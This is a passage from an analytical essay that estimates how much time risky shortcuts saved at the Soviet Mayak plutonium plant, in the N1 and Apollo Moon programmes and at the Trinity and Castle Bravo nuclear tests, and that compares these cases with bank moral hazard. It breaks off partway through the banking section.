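The makeshift metal workshop may have saved more time. Staff purified and shaped the first plutonium largely by hand, in barrack-like buildings with ordinary fume cupboards. Many inhaled plutonium dust, and doctors later diagnosed 123 people with severe lung scarring caused by the dust. New workshops opened only in the early 1950s, so waiting for them could have delayed the bomb by a year or more. But Bochkareva writes that conditions in the new workshops were hardly better. Adding sealed boxes, respirators and showers to the old buildings would presumably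 have protected people more than the new workshops did, and taken less time.

Haste also wasted time. When the chemical plant started up, the expected precipitate did not appear. The staff eventually discovered that they had blown the whole solution into the ventilation system.

### Saving the fuel in January 1949

The clearest choice between protecting lives and saving time came a few months after the reactor started. Nobody had run long tests of aluminium in contact with water and graphite in a hot reactor. By January 1949, the aluminium tubes that held the fuel had corroded so badly that water was leaking into the graphite, and on 20 January the operators shut the reactor down. It contained about 150 tonnes of uranium in some 39,000 small metal cylinders.

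Medvedev describes two ways to empty the reactor. The safe way, which the design intended, was to drop the cylinders into a pool below and then send them to the chemical plant. But the drop could damage their thin casings and make them unfit for reuse, and the country did not have enough uranium for a second load. The other way was to pull the fuel out through the top, sort it by hand and put the undamaged cylinders back. He quotes a Soviet account that described the choice as "whether to save the people, or to save the uranium load". Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who ran the bomb project, decided with its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, and two senior managers to save the uranium. The work took 39 days.

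Accounts differ on who did the work and how long it took. The reactor's chief engineer recalled that all the male staff took part, along with thousands of prisoners. Bochkareva mentions only the male staff, and describes several days of continuous work rather than more than five weeks. Medvedev is certain that there were more victims than at Chernobyl, but he also says their number is unknown and gives no figures to support the comparison.

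His uranium figures allow a rough estimate of the time saved. Soviet mines supplied almost 25 tonnes of uranium metal in 1947 and about twice that in 1948. If mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia supplied the same amount, a new load of 150 tonnes would have taken about 18 months to produce at the 1948 rate. Output was growing, so a year might have been enough.

This delay would have applied to the second load, but not necessarily to the first bomb, because the old fuel already contained plutonium. A reactor of this kind makes a little under a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. Five months at full power would therefore have produced about 13 kilograms, and a bomb of the American type needed about 6. But the reactor had lost time to accidents, and the new chemical plant could not recover all the plutonium. Nobody at the time could calculate whether there was enough for one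 bomb. The safe method would have delayed only later bombs if there was enough, but otherwise it would have delayed the first test by a year or more.

The margin seems to have been small. Cochran, Norris and Bukharin (1995), in *Making the Russian Bomb*, recount that shortly before the test Stalin asked whether the plutonium would be enough for two weaker bombs, and the chief designer, Yuli Khariton, told him it would not.

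The reactor had started without a long test of its tubes, and this shortcut helped cause the emergency. Such a test might have shown that the first set needed an anti-corrosion coating, which the replacements had. But the corrosion took about five months to become obvious, so a proper test could have taken longer than the repair.

### Waste in the Techa River

The designers planned to discharge up to 10 curies of liquid waste a day into the Techa, a small river beside the plant. They had not found a better solution in the time they had, and their treatment system was still at the laboratory stage. The plant actually discharged about 4,300 curies a day, according to Kosenko, with additional releases of up to 100,000 curies a day. The total was about 3 million curies.

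Standring and colleagues date about 98% of the radioactivity to between December 1949 and November 1951, after the first bomb test, so most of it did nothing to speed up that bomb. The discharges helped Mayak meet the government's demand for much more plutonium in 1950, when the plant's waste tanks were already overflowing. But Wieser and colleagues attribute almost half of the total to accidental releases in the autumn of 1951, which saved no time.

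The plant also had somewhere other than the river to put its waste. In 1951 a government committee approved Lake Karachay, a bog on the plant's own land, for the most radioactive liquid. Karachay became one of the most contaminated places in the world, and its water seeped into the ground. But the bog had been there from the beginning, and using it earlier would have spared the villages much of their exposure, probably with little delay to production.

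The 41 villages downstream had 23,500 inhabitants in 1950. Most of them drank river water, and nobody measured its radioactivity until July 1951. The authorities moved about 7,500 people away between 1953 and the early 1960s, but by then those people had received most of their dose. Average doses in their villages ranged from 3.5 to 170 rem. Official reports cited by Medvedev list 935 cases of radiation sickness along the river.

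Kosenko, a physician who treated some of these villagers, later asked Mayak's operators why they had not at least dug wells. They replied that they had hoped the river would dilute the waste. The authorities did not warn the villagers because they did not want to reveal what the plant was doing. Neither wells nor a warning would have delayed the bomb much, so some of the harm did nothing to speed up production.

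The largest release came on 29 September 1957, when the cooling of a waste tank failed unnoticed and the waste heated up to 350 °C and exploded. According to Rabl, the explosion released 20 million curies. About 90% of this fell close to the site, and the rest spread over up to 20,000 square kilometres, where 270,000 people lived. The authorities evacuated more than 10,000 of them. Standring and colleagues report that 1,054 people in the three nearest villages received an average of 57 rem to the bone marrow. Mayak began storing such waste in tanks only in 1953, so the explosion did not result from making the 1949 bomb.

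### An estimate of the time gained

The accounts of Mayak record what the managers decided and often why, but not how many months each decision saved. The last column of this table is therefore guesswork based on the evidence above.

| Shortcut | What is documented | Time gained before the first test |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs with the reactor running | Managers feared missing the deadline | Two weeks or more |
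| Early processing of fuel | Staff broke the 20-day rule | Up to three weeks |
| Makeshift metal workshop | New workshops opened in the early 1950s | One to several months |
| Reuse of fuel in 1949 | There was no uranium for a second load | Nothing, or a year or more |
| Waste discharged into the river | Treatment was not ready | Probably little |

Excluding the reuse of fuel, the shortcuts probably brought the first test forward by two to six months. If the fuel in the reactor did not contain enough plutonium for a bomb, the total time saved, including reuse, could be about a year and a half. Neither figure subtracts the time lost through haste, so the net gain may have been smaller.

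### Uranium, espionage and priority

Other causes probably mattered more. The supply of uranium limited how early the reactor could start. Its operators loaded all the uranium the country had collected, even defective pieces, so finishing the building sooner would not have helped much. Cochran and colleagues report that a Soviet commission brought back 100 tonnes of uranium from Germany in 1945. That was about two years of Soviet output at the 1948 rate, so without it the reactor might have started a year or two later.

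The Soviet uranium supply depended on forced labour. At the end of 1944, only 500 people worked in the uranium industry, and its managers could not find volunteers for the remote mines. Stalin then handed the industry to the secret police, who sent prisoners and deportees to the mines. The main mining enterprise processed about 10,000 tonnes of ore by the end of 1945 and 176,000 tonnes by the end of 1947. Forced labour may therefore have saved more time than accepting the radiation doses did, although good pay and housing might have attracted some of the same workers.

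Espionage also saved the Soviet program time. Kurchatov began to see intelligence reports in early 1943 and wrote that they would let Soviet scientists skip laborious stages of research. The first Soviet bomb was almost an exact copy of the American design. Historians often estimate that espionage saved one or two years. The upper end of that range fits with the 1951 test of a lighter and more powerful Soviet design.

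The project also had absolute priority from August 1945. Before that it was small, with 74 people at Kurchatov's laboratory in April 1944. After Hiroshima, Stalin demanded a bomb in the shortest possible time and put the project under Beria, who could supply almost unlimited prison labour.

These time savings cannot simply be added together, because a copied bomb design is useless without plutonium and a faster chemical plant is useless without fuel to process.

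Historians also disagree about how much of the danger the managers chose. Bochkareva blames most of the design errors on the novelty of the work and on ignorance about radiation. Rabl blames a disregard for basic safety standards. Holloway (2004), reviewing Arkadii Kruglov's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, writes that in Kruglov's account the determination to get quick results led to the neglect of workers' health. Both explanations are partly right. The designers could not have foreseen every leak, but the managers knowingly accepted danger when they saved the fuel in 1949 and when they kept the reactor running during repairs. Only time saved by such deliberate choices counts as a gain from indifference.

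It is also unclear how much protecting workers would have slowed production once people understood the dangers. Bochkareva claims that later Soviet plants, including one at Tomsk, avoided overexposing their staff, which would suggest that protection was practical. But Cochran and colleagues say the Tomsk plant operated for years without even a basic understanding of radiation protection.

### Who bore the risk

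Most of the danger at Mayak was *externalized risk*, which falls on people other than those who chose to take it. A former worker quoted by Kosenko described soldiers who wiped up highly radioactive spills with rags and buckets. They received about 5 roentgens on each visit, and new soldiers replaced them after three months and a total of 45 roentgens. Few of the soldiers, prisoners and villagers had agreed to the danger or even knew about it, unlike the astronauts in the Moon race.

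Some of the people in charge shared the risk, though Stalin, who set the pace from Moscow, did not. Kurchatov sorted fuel himself in 1949, and a film badge in the plant's museum records that he once received 42 roentgens in a single day. He died in 1960, aged 57. Medvedev is sure that radiation shortened Kurchatov's life, though this is hard to establish for one person.

No accident at Mayak could have killed everyone or ended the Soviet state, so Soviet leaders could make all of these choices while caring a great deal about their own survival. The case is therefore evidence of what a government can gain by disregarding other people's deaths, but it provides little evidence about a principal that does not mind a shared catastrophe.

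For the same reason, the United States had little to fear from Soviet accidents and no need to match Soviet methods. It had been making plutonium for four years when Mayak produced its first batch. It also did not use the accidents against the Soviet Union. According to Rabl, the CIA had a clear picture of the 1957 explosion by 1960, but the US government long kept the evidence from the public, partly to avoid questions about safety at Hanford.

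## The Moon race and the cost of skipped tests

While the shortcuts at Mayak probably saved some months, several shortcuts in the race to the Moon wasted far more time than they saved. The clearest case is the N1, the Soviet Moon rocket. Its builders never fired the complete first stage on the ground, and all four launches failed. The American Saturn V was about the same size and had only one partial failure.

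| | N1 | Saturn V |
|---|---|---|
| Launch weight | About 2,800 tonnes | About 2,900 tonnes |
| First-stage engines | 30 | 5 |
| Ground firing of the complete first stage | Never | Before every flight |
| First launch | February 1969 | November 1967 |
| Launches | 4 | 13 |
| Full successes | 0 | 12 |

### What a stage firing tests

In a static firing, engineers clamp a stage to a stand, fill its tanks and run all the engines together, ideally for as long as they would run in flight. Single-engine tests don't show how the engines affect each other. Thirty engines shake the same structure, heat the same compartment and draw on the same tanks, and their wiring can pick up interference. If something breaks on a stand, engineers can often stop the test and examine the parts.

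The N1 needed this test more than most rockets because it had so many engines. Boris Chertok, a deputy to chief designer Sergei Korolev, led the work on its engine-monitoring system, KORD. He recounts in *Rockets and People* (2011) that engine trouble caused at least two failures per 100 launches even in proven missiles. If each of the 42 engines on the N1's three main stages had a 2% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure was 1 − 0.98^42, or 57%. KORD was therefore meant to shut down a failing engine and the one opposite it, to keep the thrust balanced. The first stage could lose two such pairs and still fly, but nobody had tried KORD with all 30 of the stage's engines running.

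### Why the N1 went without one

In 1962, with Korolev's consent, officials removed a first-stage test stand from the government decree on the N1. Korolev hoped to save money by firing single engines on existing stands. His deputy for testing, Leonid Voskresenskiy, demanded stands for every stage, but Chertok admits that nobody else dared to side with Voskresenskiy publicly.

The first stage's size was also a practical obstacle to testing. It was 17 metres wide, too large to move by rail, so workers had to assemble it at the launch site in Kazakhstan. Testing it would have required a stand there or the use of one of the two launch pads as a stand. The upper stages were easier to handle, and engineers fired the engines for the second, third and fourth stages at a site north of Moscow, according to Zak.

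The engines also could not be fired and then flown without a rebuild, because some of their valves worked by explosive charges and could operate only once. Sergei Khrushchev, a rocket engineer and the Soviet leader's son, said the factory tested two engines from each batch of six and used others in the rocket. A stand could have tested the first stage's design, but not the individual engines that would fly, which the Americans did test.

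The official schedule left no time for a test stand, because it called for the first flight in 1965. Hardly anyone believed that date. Vladimir Barmin, who was building the launch site, pointed out that his deadline for handing it over was 31 December 1965, which left no time to prepare a launch that year. The rocket flew more than three years late, so a stand begun in 1962 might well have been ready in time. Leaving it out probably saved more money than time, and the launch site was already short of money.

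### Four failures

On 21 February 1969, electrical interference from the explosive valves made KORD shut down a healthy engine and its opposite at liftoff. Vibration then broke two thin sensor tubes, and the leaking gas and kerosene caught fire. After 69 seconds the fire had burned through cable insulation, and the resulting stray current made KORD shut down the other 28 engines. A ground firing would very likely have revealed the interference and the vibration. Chertok calls the failure the logical result of economizing on ground tests. He had a reason to blame the missing test stand, since his own system had shut the engines down, but the sequence of events supports his explanation.

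The second launch, on 3 July 1969, was the most destructive. The oxygen pump of one engine exploded just before liftoff. The rocket rose about 200 metres and fell back onto the pad, where some 2,500 tonnes of propellant burned and exploded. The engine's makers blamed a loose metal object in the pump. One of Chertok's colleagues privately thought that the pump's rotor had shifted and struck its casing. The pump had melted, so the investigators could not determine which explanation was right, but the makers' explanation had the advantage of allowing flights to continue. Test-firing a complete stage might have exposed a flaw shared by the pumps, but engineers could have found a defect in that one engine only by firing that engine.

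In June 1971 the third rocket began to roll faster than its control nozzles could correct, and it broke up after about 50 seconds. The swirling exhaust of its 30 engines had produced an unexpected twisting force. A test stand with the right instruments might have measured part of this force, but in flight the air rushing past the rocket also affects the exhaust.

The fourth rocket, in November 1972, flew for 107 seconds, almost to the end of the first stage's burn. According to the usual explanation, the planned shutdown of the six central engines sent a pressure wave through the fuel lines and broke them. A full-length ground firing would have included that shutdown and had a good chance of revealing the problem.

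The missing test therefore probably explains the first and fourth failures, and possibly parts of the other two. The Soviet programme learned from its flights, but each one used up a whole rocket.

### Late money and rival designers

Even a perfect N1 launch in February 1969 would probably not have won the Moon race for the Soviet Union. At that point, five months before Apollo 11 landed, the Soviet lander had not yet flown, and Vasily Mishin, Korolev's successor, was promising a landing by the end of 1970.

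The Soviet rush to build Moon rockets was partly a way to protect the programme from its own government. The United States chose the Moon as its goal in May 1961, but the Soviet government did not make a landing the N1's main purpose in space exploration until August 1964. Chertok recalls that earlier that year the military had almost stopped paying for the launch site. Officials advised the designers to understate the cost to avoid frightening the Politburo. One official suggested starting production quickly, because hardly anyone would dare to cancel a project that large.

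The effort was also divided. According to a NASA history, Korolev asked in 1965 for all resources to go to the N1, while his rival Vladimir Chelomey was developing a separate flight around the Moon. The government gave Korolev the spacecraft for that flight but kept Chelomey's rocket, so two largely separate lunar projects continued.

Korolev also quarrelled with Valentin Glushko, the leading Soviet engine designer. Participants kept returning to this clash when they explained the N1's failure, though managerial gridlock, shortages and technical limits had also plagued the project from the start (Siddiqi 2014, *Fighting Each Other*). Glushko wanted to use toxic propellants that ignite on contact. Korolev considered them too dangerous for a crewed rocket and turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, a jet-engine designer with little experience of rockets. The safer choice may have delayed the N1, although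 the large engine Glushko offered had serious problems of its own. RussianSpaceWeb reports that when Glushko took over the design bureau in 1974, he told Chertok that nobody could build a Moon base with "rotten" engines. He then ended the N1 programme.

The late start and divided effort best explain why the Soviet Union lost the race, while the lack of testing better explains why its rocket never worked. The two causes overlap, since a programme with more money could have afforded a test stand.

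### Two fatal accidents in 1967

On 27 January 1967 a fire killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee in the Apollo 1 spacecraft during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure, which makes many materials burn fiercely. The hatch opened inward, so the pressure from the fire held it shut. Even in good conditions it took at least 90 seconds to open.

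NASA knew about several of these dangers. The crew had complained about flammable netting and Velcro in 1966, and the programme's manager had ordered it removed but did not make sure that it was. The spacecraft had also arrived at the launch site with more than 100 planned changes unfinished. Schedule pressure helps explain these lapses, but habit and the need to save weight better explain the use of pure oxygen. Earlier American crews had flown with it safely, and because the rocket held no fuel, managers did not classify the rehearsal as hazardous.

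The first crewed Apollo flight was delayed about 20 months, from February 1967 to October 1968. The Moon landing was probably delayed much less, because the Saturn V and the lander were not ready either and work on them continued.

Soyuz 1 was a more direct gamble. The Soviet Union had not flown anyone for two years, and its leaders wanted two spacecraft to dock and exchange crew members. All three attempts to fly the new Soyuz uncrewed had gone badly. Controllers could not point the first one properly, and it destroyed itself on the way down. The second never left the pad, where its escape rocket fired by accident and set the launcher on fire. The third came down in the Aral Sea with a hole in its heat shield and sank.

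Vladimir Komarov took off in the next Soyuz on 23 April 1967. A solar panel failed to open, and the second spacecraft stayed on the ground. Komarov died the next day when his parachutes failed. Managers do not seem to have known about the parachute fault, but they knew that no Soyuz had completed a flight without faults. A popular story says that engineers had listed 203 defects before the launch, but the evidence for it is weak. The next crewed Soyuz flew in October 1968, 18 months after the accident.

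### Two risks that saved time

NASA had tested its earlier Saturn I rocket in steps. The rocket's first four flights carried dummy upper stages and spanned 17 months. George Mueller, who took charge of NASA's crewed flights in 1963, ordered that the Saturn V fly with all its stages working from the first launch. Wernher von Braun, whose team developed the rocket, doubted the plan at first but later said that a 1969 landing would have been impossible without it. If testing the Saturn V in steps would have taken as long as it did for the Saturn I, Mueller's decision saved more than a year.

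The first launch, Apollo 4, succeeded in November 1967. On the second, in April 1968, the rocket shook badly, two second-stage engines shut down early and the third stage failed to restart. But the rocket reached orbit and sent back enough data for engineers to trace the faults. One was a break in a fuel line that had passed its ground tests only because frost had formed on it and damped the vibration. No frost formed in the vacuum of space, and the line broke. Even thorough ground testing can therefore miss a fault that a flight reveals.

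Both programmes flew their Moon rockets with all stages on the first launch, but only the Americans had already fired each complete stage on the ground. The N1's upper stages never started in flight, so the Soviet programme lost them four times without learning how they performed.

The second American gamble was Apollo 8. In August 1968 the lander was late, and NASA managers proposed sending the main spacecraft to the Moon without it. The crew would have no second spacecraft to fall back on and would depend on a single engine to get home. They would also be the first people to ride a Saturn V, whose last flight had gone wrong. Before going ahead, the managers waited for ground tests of the repairs and for Apollo 7, which tested the spacecraft in Earth orbit for 11 days.

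Apollo 8 orbited the Moon in December 1968. It made an intermediate test flight unnecessary and probably saved two or three months. Apollo 11 landed five months before the end of the decade, so NASA might have met its deadline anyway. Apollo 8's success does not prove the risk was worth taking, since a crew stranded in lunar orbit could have stopped the programme for years.

Fear of the Soviet programme contributed to such decisions. NASA writes that Soviet tests with an N1 on its pad in late 1967 significantly influenced Apollo. American satellites had photographed that rocket, but it was a mock-up, and the first N1 launch was more than a year away.

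### When a shortcut saves time

Suppose that skipping a test saves t months, and that p is the chance of a serious fault which the test would have caught. Finding the fault during the test costs l months of repairs, while finding it later costs L months. On average, skipping the test saves time only if

t > p(L − l).

Komarov took off about 2.5 months after the last uncrewed Soyuz flight. If another uncrewed test would have delayed the first crewed flight by the same amount, skipping it saved about 2.5 months. The accident caused an 18-month delay. If repairs after an uncrewed crash would have taken six months, skipping the test made sense only if the chance of such a fault was below about 21%. After all three earlier attempts had gone badly, nobody could reasonably have put the chance that low. For the Saturn V, flying all stages at once saved perhaps 12 months. Even if a failure had added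 24 months, this was worthwhile as long as the chance of failure was below 50%, and the earlier ground firings made failure much less likely.

L depends largely on what a failure destroys. Ballistic missiles were cheap enough to test by flying them. After the first two N1 failures, Marshal Nikolay Krylov, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, wrote that designers typically used up 20 to 60 missiles before a new type was reliable. He argued that nobody could do this with a rocket as large as the N1, and called for engines that could be run on the ground and then flown. Chertok agreed, but reusable engines would not be ready before 1972, so the programme made smaller repairs and kept flying the old engines.

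The second N1 launch destroyed its pad, which took well over a year to rebuild, and melted the pump that investigators needed to examine. The next launch came almost two years later. A second pad nearby had survived almost unharmed, so most of that delay was probably due to changes to the rocket.

However, a programme that is likely to lose a race may take a gamble that causes delay on average, because a small chance of quick success is its only hope of winning. The second N1 was supposed to fly around the Moon less than two weeks before Apollo 11 took off, although Chertok's colleagues thought this would take a miracle.

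In all these cases, the losses fell mainly on the programme that took the risk. When the N1 exploded, the United States lost nothing and had no reason to copy Soviet methods. A growth maximizer that did not care about its crews would still have wanted to test the N1's first stage, because it needed a working rocket. The Moon race therefore shows how much harm bad engineering gambles can do, but not how much a competitor gains when the damage falls on everyone.

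## The first nuclear tests and the chance of igniting the atmosphere

In July 1942, physicists met in Berkeley, California, to plan an atomic bomb. Edward Teller asked whether the bomb's heat could start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the air, which would have been a disaster for everyone. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists eight people at the meeting, including Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski.

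Teller was already interested in fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. The group hoped that a fission bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, could ignite a tank of heavy hydrogen. If so, it might also ignite the nitrogen in the air. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, about the danger. Compton later recalled that the two men thought they needed more experiments to rule it out (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*).

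In a 1991 interview, which Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints in full, Bethe said that his calculation had shown ignition to be "incredibly unlikely" and that Teller and Oppenheimer were soon convinced. But when the project exploded the first bomb, in the Trinity test of 16 July 1945, nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

### Energy gained and energy lost

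Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret Los Alamos report in August 1946, a year after the test. A reaction can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. The three physicists calculated both rates and deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure.

To estimate the energy gained, they mainly considered collisions between two nitrogen nuclei, because nitrogen makes up most of the air and its nuclei are less stable than those of oxygen. They assumed that every collision with enough energy led to fusion and that each fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the amount produced when two nitrogen nuclei turn into magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus).

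Energy is lost mainly through radiation. Hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, and the electrons give off X-rays when nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes.

The ratio of losses to gains, which the report calls the "safety factor", is in the thousands at lower temperatures and falls to about 1.6 at just over 10 MeV, or roughly 120 billion degrees. Since it never falls below 1, the reaction always dies out. Wiescher and Langanke put the temperature of the air in a real nuclear explosion at only a few million degrees.

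A bomb would also have to heat a large enough volume of air. The alpha particles travel about 57 metres through air, so in a smaller fireball they would carry their energy out of the hot region. To heat a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV, a bomb would have to fission about 1,500 tonnes of material and put all the energy into the air. Trinity fissioned roughly 1 kilogram, and the physicists thought at most 1% of a bomb's energy would be available for this heating. Trinity therefore fell short by a factor of more than 100 million. In a much larger fireball, electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, which would quench the reaction further.

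The report still ends by mentioning a "distant probability" that the air could burn in some less simple way, and it calls for more work because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the fusion rates and found them lower than the report had assumed. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory calculated that even a bomb of 20 million megatons could ignite the oceans only if they contained about 20 times as much heavy hydrogen as they do.

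It is less clear how much of this argument existed before Trinity. Bethe said the question was settled by then, and there are references to a 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller. But in October 1945 Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then depended on extrapolating further from known facts. Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb and had a reason to make it look safe by comparison, so the letter is weak evidence that he was worried in July.

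### Compton's three in a million

The best-known estimate of the risk appeared 14 years after the test, when the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for *American Weekly*. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. Horgan gives one in three million, nine times lower, but most later accounts agree with Kent.

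Kent, a physicist, could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced such a number. The 1946 report contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. Kent nevertheless thinks Compton probably did give the number, because Compton never corrected an article that portrayed him as gambling with the future of humanity.

Bethe gave more than one explanation. In the 1970s he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance of ignition. In 2000 he suggested, through an intermediary, that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head". He also told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations. If that is right, Compton may well have given Buck the number, but he could hardly have used it as a test in 1945.

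The limit would have been very strict for wartime. Suppose the bomb raised the Allies' chance of victory by ten percentage points. By the rule in the first section's worked example, someone who accepts a risk of at most three in a million has an enmity of about 0.00003. Measured against an Allied victory, that person would consider extinction about 33,000 times as bad as a German victory. This fits another remark that Buck attributed to Compton, also quoted in Nautilus, that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

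### Who decided, and what waiting would have cost

Physicists building the bomb also judged whether it was safe, and secrecy kept almost everyone else from checking their work. Some senior officials had at least heard of the danger. James Conant, a top science administrator on the project, watched the Trinity test and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire when the flash lasted longer than he expected. People had been joking about that possibility a few minutes earlier. Bethe recalled that Fermi offered bets on ignition to relieve the tension, while Bethe himself worried that the bomb would fail to go off.

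Outsiders could object only after Trinity. Before an underwater test in 1946, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman warned that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. He admitted he was no expert in nuclear physics, and he mainly feared a public backlash against science. Kent argues that society should agree on acceptable limits well before a risky experiment and involve experts who have no stake in it, neither of which happened before Trinity.

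By July 1945, a few months' delay would not have let another country build a bomb first. The original reason for haste had ended with Germany's surrender in May, Japan was far from building one, and the Soviet Union would not test one for another four years.

Delay could still have led to more deaths, because the war in Asia was killing perhaps 100,000 people or more a month. The world had about 2.3 billion people, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone equals about 7,000 expected deaths. If a month's delay prolonged the war by a month, and only people then alive count, waiting would have reduced expected deaths only if it removed a risk of more than about 1 in 23,000. But historians disagree about how much the bomb hastened Japan's surrender, so delay may have led to fewer deaths than this assumes. Counting future generations would also justify waiting to remove a much smaller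 risk.

With more time, the project could have had a fresh team check the theory in a few weeks. But measuring the fusion rates required a special accelerator, which Oak Ridge built only in the 1950s. Even an urgent effort to measure them might have taken a year or more.

### The error at Castle Bravo

Nine years later, Los Alamos greatly underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb, which it exploded at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954 in the Castle Bravo test. The Nuclear Weapon Archive gives the predicted yield as 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, almost twice the predicted maximum. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that the explosion trapped scientists in their bunkers and affected ships outside the calculated danger zone. The fallout, which spread over 7,000 square miles according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, contributed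 to the pressure for the 1963 test ban.

The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a reaction in which fast neutrons split lithium-7 and produce tritium, which fuses easily. About 40% of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, and they supposedly treated the rest, lithium-7, as inert. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses this story as a dramatic example of a model that left something out.

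The story is apparently wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that modern calculations at Los Alamos give lithium-7 only a minor role in the yield, and that a separate check at Livermore gave similar results. Physicists in early 1954 did underestimate how much tritium lithium-7 produces, by a factor of more than six, but this did not cause the error in the predicted yield. Bates and Chadwick suspect other flaws in the original calculations, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, but think the reason may never be fully understood.

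This makes Bravo a more worrying example, because reviewers can guard against an overlooked reaction by listing reactions more completely, but they can do little about an error whose cause nobody knows. A false explanation also circulated for decades, even inside the laboratory that had made the mistake.

An error as large as Bravo's would not have made Trinity dangerous. If the 1946 report had underestimated the energy from fusion by a factor of 2.5, the lowest safety factor would be 0.64 instead of 1.6, and a large enough region at 10 MeV might keep burning until other losses stopped it. But no bomb could produce such a region, so Trinity could have ignited the air only if the physicists had been wrong in some much more basic way.

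### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues explain how to allow for such basic errors. A safety calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The full probability is then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the calculated risk of catastrophe is one in a billion, but the argument behind the calculation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the calculated risk. Nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw, so a more precise calculation based on the same argument would hardly change the total.

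The chance that a complex argument contains a flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many errors never lead to a retraction. They also describe how physicists noticed a gap in the safety case for a particle collider in New York State only after the collider had run for five years. The Bravo test shows that even expert bomb designers can be badly wrong, but it is famous because of their error, so it is weak evidence of how often experts make such errors.

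Compton's figure makes more sense as an allowance for error in the calculation. If the calculation ruled out ignition but had a 1% chance of being flawed, and the chance of ignition was 3 in 10,000 if it was flawed, the total risk was three in a million. Nobody is known to have reasoned this way in 1945. The 3 in 10,000 figure would have been close to a guess, and Bethe would have considered it far too high.

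The best way to reduce this kind of risk is to find independent arguments, so that a catastrophe requires all of them to fail. Radiation losses and the size of the fireball each gave the physicists a separate reason to think the atmosphere would not ignite. Bethe also recalled that Los Alamos later found it very difficult to ignite even liquid heavy hydrogen, which fuses much more easily than nitrogen. But the same few people produced most of these arguments from the same physics, so the arguments were less independent than they looked.

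### What an indifferent project could have skipped

The physicists cared whether the world survived, but they still relied on their own estimate of the risk when they ran the test. Their conclusion was right, but they were judging a project they had worked on for years, and if they had made a basic mistake, hardly anyone could have caught it.

An insulated principal, whose goals would survive the catastrophe, would have had no reason to estimate the chance of igniting the atmosphere. Skipping the estimate would have saved very little, because a few theorists did the work while others built the bomb. Indifference would have been a large advantage only if the estimate had been alarming or unclear, because a careful project would then have stopped.

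A growth maximizer would have wanted an estimate of the risk, since it would die with everyone else, but a rough estimate would have been enough. In the first section's example, it accepted any risk below 29%. If the argument against ignition had a 1% chance of being flawed, the total risk could hardly exceed 1%, and the growth maximizer could have tested at once. Someone who took Compton's limit literally would also have had to show that ignition was very unlikely even if the argument was flawed, which might have meant waiting for the accelerator measurements. A strict limit can delay a careful principal by a year or more even when the danger does not exist.

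A rival could not have gained much from that delay in this case. Whether air can burn is a fact of nature, so everyone would have learned the answer from the first test. If a reckless rival had tested first without igniting the air, a careful project with a finished bomb could have followed within days, with no added risk of ignition. If the air could burn, the careful project's restraint would only have delayed the disaster until the rival's test, unless the project used that time to stop the rival.

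## Banks that gamble with other people's losses

Bank owners are much better protected from their own mistakes than the physicists who tested the first atomic bomb, who would have died with everyone else if the air had caught fire. When a bank's loss is very large, other people bear most of it. This can lead to *moral hazard*, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. Banking offers better evidence than bombs or Moon rockets, since thousands of banks publish accounts every year and work under rules that change on known dates.

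### How banks pass on their losses

A bank's equity is what its owners would have left if the bank repaid everything it owes. Under limited liability, the owners can lose this equity but nothing more. If the bank's losses exceed its equity, its lenders lose the rest.

Lenders who understand this will charge a risky bank more interest or refuse to lend to it. Deposit guarantees remove much of that pressure, because depositors have little reason to care what a bank does with their money if the state will repay them. Governments have good reason to offer guarantees, because frightened depositors can ruin even a sound bank by all withdrawing at once.

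Governments also rescue banks they never promised to rescue, and lenders who expect this behave much like insured depositors. According to one account in American Action Forum's *Reconsidering Too Big to Fail*, the expectation goes back to 1984, when the US government rescued Continental Illinois. The bank had funded risky investments with unguaranteed deposits from around the world.

### A position that pays in most years

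Suppose a bank with equity of 5 starts selling insurance against a rare event. In 98 years out of 100, the new business earns 1, and in the other two it loses 60. The possible loss is a *tail risk*, a rare but very large loss that doesn't show up in most years.

| | Normal year (98%) | Bad year (2%) | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | +1 | −5 | +0.88 |
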